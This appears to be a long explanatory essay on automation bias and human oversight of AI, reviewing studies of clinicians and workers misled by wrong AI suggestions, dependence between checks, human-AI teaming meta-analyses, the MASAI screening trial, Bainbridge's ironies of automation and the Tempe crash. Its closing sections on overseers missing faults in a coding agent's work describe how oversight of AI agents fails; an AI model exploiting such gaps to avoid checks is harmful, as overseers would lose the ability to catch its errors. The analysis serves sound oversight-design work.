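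*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), that found much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

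These gaps compare the radiologists' scores with right suggestions to their scores with wrong ones, so they combine two effects. Wrong suggestions lowered the scores, and right ones may have raised them above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians trained in AI would be misled by faulty ChatGPT suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians assigned the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course didn't make them immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, since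 every participant had taken it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Wrong advice reduced the professionals' accuracy significantly below that baseline, which is stronger evidence of harm than a study without a baseline can provide. Correct advice improved their decisions a great deal, so people who learned to ignore the AI would lose that benefit.

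Doctors may copy less from AI systems in ordinary practice than in experiments. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

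### Effort, difficulty and time pressure

Beck and colleagues tested a question much like the one the agent asked about tray 12. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI" and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

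The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to reject it. The report uses it as an example of automation bias because the extra work made people miss more of the AI's errors. But the extra work also made them reject fewer correct suggestions, and they were no less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

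The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Some results suggest that participants were confused rather than deferential. They caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but it took specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% of participants accepted it. If they had mainly been deferring to the AI, most of them should have accepted that figure.

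People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. This is only a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had completed the survey of attitudes. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no measurable difference to later answers, though the researchers had expected first impressions to matter more. Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, so the effect may depend on the task.

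The experiment also suggests that, in the cold store, accepting the agent's opinion should take the worker about as much effort as rejecting it, at least when a wrong "yes" could destroy good vaccine or let damaged vaccine through. If she can accept with one tap but has to write an explanation and send a photograph to reject, she will probably reject less often.

Time pressure had less effect in the pathology study than Rosbach and colleagues had expected. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts changed a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

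There was better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. Researchers often measure such reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In the table's example of anchoring, the worker's first estimate is 60%, the agent suggests 80% and she reports 75%, so she gave the advice a weight of 15 / 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues estimated that experts gave the AI a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it.

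Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but it is not necessarily a mistake. If an expert and an AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best estimate gives each a weight of 0.5. The average weight the experts gave the AI was close to this, which is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which of the two is more accurate. However, the experts had trouble telling when to give the AI less weight.

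### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues studied whether future army officers use AI advice better than other young people. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, usually from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

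In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of 1,592 trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9% of 516. These totals include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicts rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice trials right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but each score came from only five trials and so measured skill crudely. The public also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

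Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. For cadets, the rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Little of the switching seems to have been specific to machines, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use advice in general than of any particular trust in computers.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, meaning that participants didn't switch to follow correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is probably much too high. The number of trials suggests that the researchers included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to reject.

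### Why a confirmation is not an observation

When the agent asks the cold-store worker to confirm that tray 12 is damaged, her reply depends partly on how the question is worded. Suppose, for illustration, that the courier's message leaves a 50% chance that the tray is damaged, and that the leading question makes her agree in 40% of the cases where she would otherwise have called the tray undamaged.

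| | "What condition is tray 12 in?" | "Tray 12 is damaged, confirm?" |
|---|---|---|
| She reports damage if the tray is damaged | 85% | 91% |
| She reports damage if the tray is sound | 3% | 42% |
| Chance of damage once she reports it | 97% | 69% |
| Chance of damage once she calls it sound | 13% | 13% |

If the worker reports damage and the agent doesn't account for how its question influenced her answer, it will assign damage a probability of 97% when it should assign 69%. It will also record that a human confirmed the damage, which may stop anyone from checking again. If she says the tray is sound, her answer remains as informative as before, because it contradicts the agent's suggestion.

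Even if the worker has good reasons to trust the agent, when she says "yes" because it is usually right, the agent counts the courier's message twice, once in its own estimate and once in her reply. Deferring to the agent can be sensible when she has to decide what to do with the tray, but it makes her a worse sensor and makes the two of them more likely to be wrong together.

A question that suggests nothing is wrong could be more dangerous. If the agent writes "Shelf 2 is fine, confirm?" and the worker agrees in 40% of the cases where she would otherwise have reported damage, her hit rate falls from 85% to 51%. Of the 200 damaged trays in the illustrative 10,000, she would pass 98 instead of 30. These errors of omission are harder to discover than mistaken reports of damage, because nobody has a reason to examine a tray that both the agent and the worker have called sound.

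The agent can avoid most of this by asking for the observation first and giving its opinion later. Even a neutral question about tray 12 contains a hint if the agent asks only about trays it suspects. It could ask her to describe trays 10 to 14 instead, which would add four inspections. After she replies, it can tell her that the courier dropped the box and ask her to look underneath tray 12. The agent should keep both answers, but treat only the first as independent of the courier's message.

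### What reduces automation bias

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's view is the remedy that fits the cold store best. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The usual drawback is that people may stick to a wrong first answer. In the aircraft experiment, everyone answered first and few changed their minds. This matters less when the person is a sensor, because the agent can combine her first answer with its own information without her help.

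Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a machine's suggestion. Some make people answer first, some make them wait for the suggestion, and some show it only if they ask. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people chose ingredients to replace in pictured meals. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with suggestions that came with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

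Workers would therefore probably resist cognitive forcing if the agent used it for every message. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which people asked repeatedly for approval stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend adding friction only at strategic points. In the cold store, the worker might have to type the tray number and describe the damage before discarding a whole batch, but not before moving one tray to another shelf.

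Explanations of AI recommendations are less effective than their popularity suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. An explanation can help a person find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

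Citations seem to make physicians more likely to accept a language model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, a supporting citation reduced the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%.

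If the citations caused these changes, they helped only if the model was right in more than about 57% of such disagreements. They may not have caused them, because the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more generous. In the cold store, the agent could instead give the worker something she can check herself. If it says "The courier dropped this box on its left side," she knows where to look, whereas a paragraph on why dropped vials tend to crack only makes damage sound more likely.

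Displaying an AI's confidence could help people decide when to rely on it, provided that the confidence matches the AI's accuracy. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. For the public, the description made almost no difference. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that began in 2026, tests a more detailed version that gives physicians the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence level for each case. Such a display would be harmful if it showed high confidence in wrong answers, so an agent's designers should compare its stated confidence with its results before showing that confidence to workers.

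The evidence on training is mixed. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse with flawed advice despite their course, whereas the cadets' results are consistent with some benefit. There is more evidence that professional experience helps. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better in the mammography experiment, and experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias among more senior trainees in breast imaging, but it calls for larger studies to confirm this. Even among very experienced radiologists, fewer than half of the ratings were correct when the suggestion was wrong. For the cold-store worker, practice at recognising damaged vials would probably help more than a general course on how AI makes mistakes.

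Accountability seems to help if people are accountable for the right thing. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's follow-up to their flight experiment, found that students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth of their group, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small (0.75 pounds), and participants didn't understand the emissions rules, which no reward would have fixed. An employer who judges the cold-store worker by how quickly she replies would give her a reason to confirm whatever the agent has inferred.

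Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on an AI. The cold-store agent could occasionally ask the worker to confirm damage to a tray that someone else has inspected and found sound, and ask neutral questions about similar trays. The difference between her false-alarm rates on the two kinds of question would show how much the agent's suggestions sway her. A measured figure could then replace the 40% in the example. The employer should tell her in advance that some questions are tests, and make sure that nobody discards a tray because of one.

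## When a second check helps, and when a person and an AI together do better than either

If the cold-store worker misses 15% of damaged trays, her employer might ask a colleague to inspect them too. If he also misses 15%, and their misses are independent, both will miss 2.25% of damaged trays (0.15 × 0.15). Of the 200 damaged trays in the illustrative 10,000, an average of 4.5 would get past the pair, compared with 30 past her alone.

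This product rule assumes that he is no more likely to miss a tray she has missed than any other tray. Often he is more likely to miss it, and the second check then catches fewer of her misses than the rule predicts.

### How much dependence costs

Dependence is the degree to which one check is more likely to fail when another has failed. THERP, Swain's error-estimation method, defines five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the probability that the second check would fail on its own, here 0.15.

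| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails after the first has failed | With N = 0.15 | Both miss | Damaged trays passed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 15% | 2.25% | 4.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 19% | 2.9% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 27% | 4.1% | 8 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 57.5% | 8.6% | 17 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 15% | 30 |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and 1 (certain failure). The weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, 14% for moderate and 50% for high.

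Dependence between checks distorts the estimated chance of joint failure most when each check is very reliable. If two checks each fail once in 1,000 times, independence implies that both fail together once in a million times. Even low dependence makes joint failure about 50 times as likely.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that Swain's handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%.

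Those estimates are rough because only one or two students failed both actions in any pair. They are also probably too high. Yang and Park assumed that without dependence a student would fail an action once in 1,000 times, but students failed one of the actions in a third of runs. Using that rate would cut one estimate from 53% to about 30%.

Analysts can also assume too much dependence. *Assessing Dependency in SPAR-H* (2017) argues that dependence should not apply often, and that errors in applying it make the probabilities inaccurate. The nuclear crews who started emergency cooling late, but in time to protect the core, are evidence for this view. But those crews had more time and new information on their second attempt, whereas two people who inspect the same tray in the same light have neither.

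Two inspectors who have never met can still miss the same trays, because some damage is harder to see. Suppose 90% of damaged trays have an obvious fault, which each inspector misses 6% of the time, and 10% have a hairline crack, which each misses 96% of the time. Each inspector still misses 15% of damaged trays overall. Together they miss 9.5%, which is worse than the rate under THERP's high dependence, and nearly all of those trays have hairline cracks. A third inspector would only bring the figure down to 8.9%, while a lamp that made the cracks visible would reduce it far more.

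### What to do when the checks disagree

Two checks also need a rule for combining them. The table assumes independent errors and gives each inspector the illustrative false-alarm rate of 3%.

| Rule | Damaged trays passed, of 200 | Sound trays discarded, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides | 30 | 294 |
| Discard if either objects | 4.5 | 579 |
| Discard only if both object | 55.5 | 9 |
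| A third inspector settles disagreements | 12 | 26 |

Compared with using a single inspector, discarding a tray when either of two inspectors objects catches about 25 more damaged trays and wastes 285 more sound ones. Requiring both to object catches about 25 fewer damaged trays and wastes 285 fewer sound ones. The employer should therefore act on either objection if passing a damaged tray is more than about 11 times as serious as wasting a sound one.

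Adding a third inspector reduces both kinds of error, but she would have to look at about 620 trays. Many breast-screening programmes accept similar extra work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how two radiologists read each examination independently, after which a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result.

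An employer can easily choose the wrong rule by accident. If the agent may discard a batch of vaccine only with the worker's approval, both of them have to object to it before it is thrown out. That protects sound stock but lets more damaged stock through. To protect patients, the employer should let either of them hold a tray back. A hold does much less harm than a mistaken discard because someone can lift the hold later.

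### A second check in the pharmacy

Hospital pharmacies rely on a second check every day. In the study by Cina and colleagues, pharmacists caught 79% of technicians' errors in filling doses. The count doesn't show why they missed the other 21%, but some errors may have been hard to see, and pharmacists may have looked less closely because they trusted the technicians.

A second check can also weaken the first, if technicians take less care because they know a pharmacist will look. For that effect to cancel the benefit in this pharmacy, technicians working without a check would have to make only about a fifth as many errors as they did with one.

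How much a second check helps depends largely on what the checker already knows. A nurse who works out the dose from the prescription before she sees the syringe is more likely to catch a colleague's calculation mistake than one who is handed the syringe and told "five milligrams." Both procedures leave two signatures on the chart, so an auditor can't tell from the signatures which one was used.

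### Multiplying a person's errors by an AI's

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the product rule to people and AI systems. It responds to a test of laboratory safety whose developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour replies that an AI should be judged by how much safer a person becomes with its help. By the product rule, a researcher who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% would together miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.

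The principle is sound, since even a mediocre check can be useful. But the 6% is correct only if the researcher's and the AI's errors are independent. If the AI checks after the researcher, THERP's formulas give 8% with moderate dependence and 13% with high dependence.

The result is worse if the researcher reads the AI's list first and relies on it. With high dependence, she misses 60% of the hazards that the AI missed, so together they miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, barely better than the 20% she would miss alone. With complete dependence, they miss 30%, and she would have done better without the AI.

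Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind and that the benefit depends on people acting on the AI's warnings. He still claims that an AI's errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses as long as the AI only advises or audits. Radpour's table of results is based on this assumption, which the paper doesn't test, and the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt it. The largest gain in the table, 35 percentage points, is for a tired researcher on a night shift, who may also be the person most tempted to trust the list.

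A person and an AI can also miss the same hazard because they were asked the same narrow question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each combined a lung nodule with a more urgent finding, such as a life-threatening form of collapsed lung. When told to report all significant findings, four language models reported nearly every urgent one. When told instead to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported 8% of the urgent findings and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 53%, with the other two models in between.

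Shin worked alone, built the scenarios from templates and used language models to judge the answers. The size of the effect also varied widely among the seven models in the wider study, and one of them usually reported the danger whatever its instructions. We therefore can't assume that the 8% holds for current models in general. But the result does show that an AI's accuracy on the hazards it was asked about may be a poor guide to how it handles other hazards.

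If the AI in Radpour's example found only 8% of hazards because its instructions concerned something else, it and the researcher would together miss 18.4% of them even if their errors were independent. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the person who asked about the nodule is likely to be looking for it too.

Shin's remedy was a separate AI check with an open-ended question, which recovered every omitted finding in a trial of 24 scenarios. The cold-store agent could similarly send a photograph of a shelf to another model and ask what is wrong, without mentioning cracked vials or passing on the worker's report.

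### Whether people and AI do better together

A second check is well suited to spotting hazards, because one correct objection can be enough. In most other decisions, someone also has to work out whose answer is right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

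On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The results differed greatly between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Person and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
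| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | +0.19 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks came from only 34 results and could be zero, although its difference from the loss on decision tasks was statistically significant. The results differed much more clearly according to whether the person or the AI was better alone.

In one of the experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

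The product rule can separate that judgement from the errors themselves. If errors were independent, at least one of them, the person or the AI, would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would reach those figures. The actual pairs fell 5 points short on birds and 19 points short on reviews. On the reviews, people rejecting too many of the AI's correct answers was probably a bigger problem than both being wrong.

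Comparing a person and an AI together with the better of the two alone is a demanding test, because the better performer is identified only after the results are in, while an employer has to choose beforehand. The comparison also uses average performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that including a person can still make sense where she prevents a few rare but very serious errors. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are weak evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

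Much of this research predates current AI systems, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

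Experiments that divided the labour between people and AI had better results on both comparisons. This is a correlation, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. Explanations from the AI were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and an agent from a different developer rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The second agent agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions based on full papers. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, models from different families may still make similar errors, so this check may have missed some mistakes.

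*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone diagnosed written cases better than physicians who had access to it. The physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Since access raised their scores by only two percentage points, the physicians probably ignored or misused much of what the model could offer.

These findings apply only indirectly to the cold store, where the agent can't inspect a tray alone and the worker already does a different part of the task. They matter more for decisions that either could make, such as whether a tray that spent an hour at 12 °C is still usable. If the agent is reliably better at that, asking the worker to reconsider each of its answers could make the decisions worse.

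### Breast screening with a planned division of work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested a planned division of work between radiologists and AI. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

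*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which means that most examinations no longer had a second human reader. Even so, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI lowered the rate. Sensitivity (the hit rate) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of healthy women were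 correctly cleared in both groups.

The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. From the group sizes in the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, we can calculate that screening found about 75 more cancers with AI, while only about 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Many of the rest may be cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial can't settle this because it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

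MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so it doesn't show that radiologists and AI together outperform the better of the two. It also can't separate the benefit of assigning second readings by risk from the benefit of helping radiologists find suspicious areas. That help may also have made the radiologists' errors depend more on the software's. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided this influence by hiding the AI's results from the two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how an examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it.

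The cold store could copy MASAI's way of assigning second checks. Suppose the agent ranks trays by risk, using couriers' messages and temperature records, and the riskiest 10% contain 80% of the damaged ones. With the illustrative error rates and independent misses, inspecting those 1,000 trays a second time would cut the number of damaged trays passed from 30 to about 10 and waste an extra 24 sound trays. Inspecting all 10,000 twice would cut it to 4.5, but would take ten times as many extra inspections and waste an extra 285 sound trays.

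Using the ranking to choose which trays get a second inspection can miss damage that the ranking doesn't predict. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening detected but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had a single reader. The cold-store agent should therefore also order a second inspection of some low-risk trays at random, or it will have little chance of finding out what its ranking misses.

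## Overseeing a system that usually works

Suppose the company that owns the cold store asks a manager in another town to oversee the AI agent. He reads its log every evening, and he can reverse its decisions or switch it off. He can catch bad reasoning from his desk. For example, if the thermometer showed 9 °C and the agent did nothing, he will see both facts in the log.

Bad observations are much harder for him to catch, because almost everything in the log about the store came from the worker. He can't tell from the log which of the trays she passed were damaged. To check the store, he needs information that doesn't come through her, such as automatic refrigerator readings or the results of an occasional visit to open a few boxes.

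His timing matters too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows a scheme by Baum and Laux that separates watching a system as it runs from reviewing its records later and from setting limits in advance. An evening review can't save a good tray that was thrown away at noon, though it may stop the agent from repeating the mistake. When a decision can't be reversed, an advance limit, such as a rule that the agent may never discard a whole batch by itself, may be the only oversight that works. Under the same scheme, an approver who says yes as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

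### The ironies of automation

Even with better information, the manager would have a job that people tend to do badly. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mainly about industrial plants, gives the classic explanation. Her argument is roughly as follows.

1. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and they automate the parts that they know how to specify.
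2. People keep whatever is left. Mostly, they watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. Watching is hard when almost nothing happens, because of the vigilance decrement. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed.
4. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An expert who has spent years watching may be close to a beginner when she finally has to act.
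5. Taking over also requires knowing what the system is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. Nobody gets that half hour in an emergency.
6. Systems tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than she did when she ran the process every day.

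The most reliable systems may therefore need the most expensive training. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors wouldn't have those skills. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same worry about AI agents: people who learn a job alongside one may never develop the expertise they would need to correct it.

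Companies often install a machine because it decides better or faster than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. If the machine processes more information than she can, and does so faster, she can't verify each decision as it happens, however much practice she has. At best she can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation can still improve results overall, even if workers lose some of their skill. Suppose a store has 100 refrigeration emergencies a year, and a worker who handles them all gets 5 wrong. An agent then takes over, handles 98 correctly and leaves her the other 2. Out of practice, she now gets 40% of them wrong. The store averages 0.8 mishandled emergencies a year instead of 5, but an employer who assumed she was as good as ever would have predicted 0.1, or one every ten years. The argument is most useful as a warning against that assumption.

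The cold-store worker would keep some of the skills Bainbridge expected people to lose. She handles the trays every day, so her eyes and hands stay in practice, and she knows which compressor sounds wrong. But she no longer practises judgement, such as deciding whether a tray that reached 12 °C is still usable, and the manager in another town practises neither judgement nor the hands-on work.

### Evidence on lost awareness and lost skill

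Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on fuller automation understood their situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. The effects were smaller for people who had kept more of the decision for themselves. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out what to do to passively receiving the system's answer.

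Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people and machines together did better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, performance and awareness were worse than with less automation. This harm was most likely once a system chose the action for people instead of helping them interpret information. The cold-store agent chooses the action all day, with messages such as "move the trays to refrigerator 2". On this evidence, a message that refrigerator 1 has warmed by two degrees in twenty minutes would be safer, because it leaves the worker to decide what to do.

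The analysis combined only eighteen experiments, and did so by statistical significance, so it gives little information about the size of the harm. The harm may also be smaller among professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it.

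The most discussed recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen, and used it for some patients but not others. Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

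That result is worrying, but the study was observational, and something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. They did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, counting those with AI), so they may have been more rushed. They also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months before. If only their skill on unaided examinations had changed, the AI-assisted rate should have been at least as high as the old one. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Perhaps the doctors had instead got used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively without them. A habit like that is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients would still have missed out on the same diagnoses.

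### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat at the wheel to intervene if the car made a mistake. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

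| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an imminent collision and starts a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car begins to slow |
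| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The car had plenty of time to react. But its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings, and whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been and so couldn't predict where she was going. The engineers had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. They relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second.

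The operator was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked away repeatedly during the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The company had made both failures more likely to kill someone. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. Some months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, who also had to log events on a screen. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, so they missed the chance to catch someone using a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

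Bainbridge's argument fits the case only in part, because nothing suggests that the operator had forgotten how to brake. She wasn't aware of what was happening on the road, and the warning came too late to change that, since drivers in experiments usually need a few seconds to take over. The design therefore worked only if she watched the road continuously through hours of uneventful driving, which people are known to be bad at. A company can blame her for using her phone, but that doesn't explain what would have happened if she had only been daydreaming.

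### People who supervise AI agents

The overseer of an AI agent usually sees finished work that looks right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each did six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a fault that the check missed in two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

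Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking of their own rather than simply accepting the code, but they often checked the wrong things.

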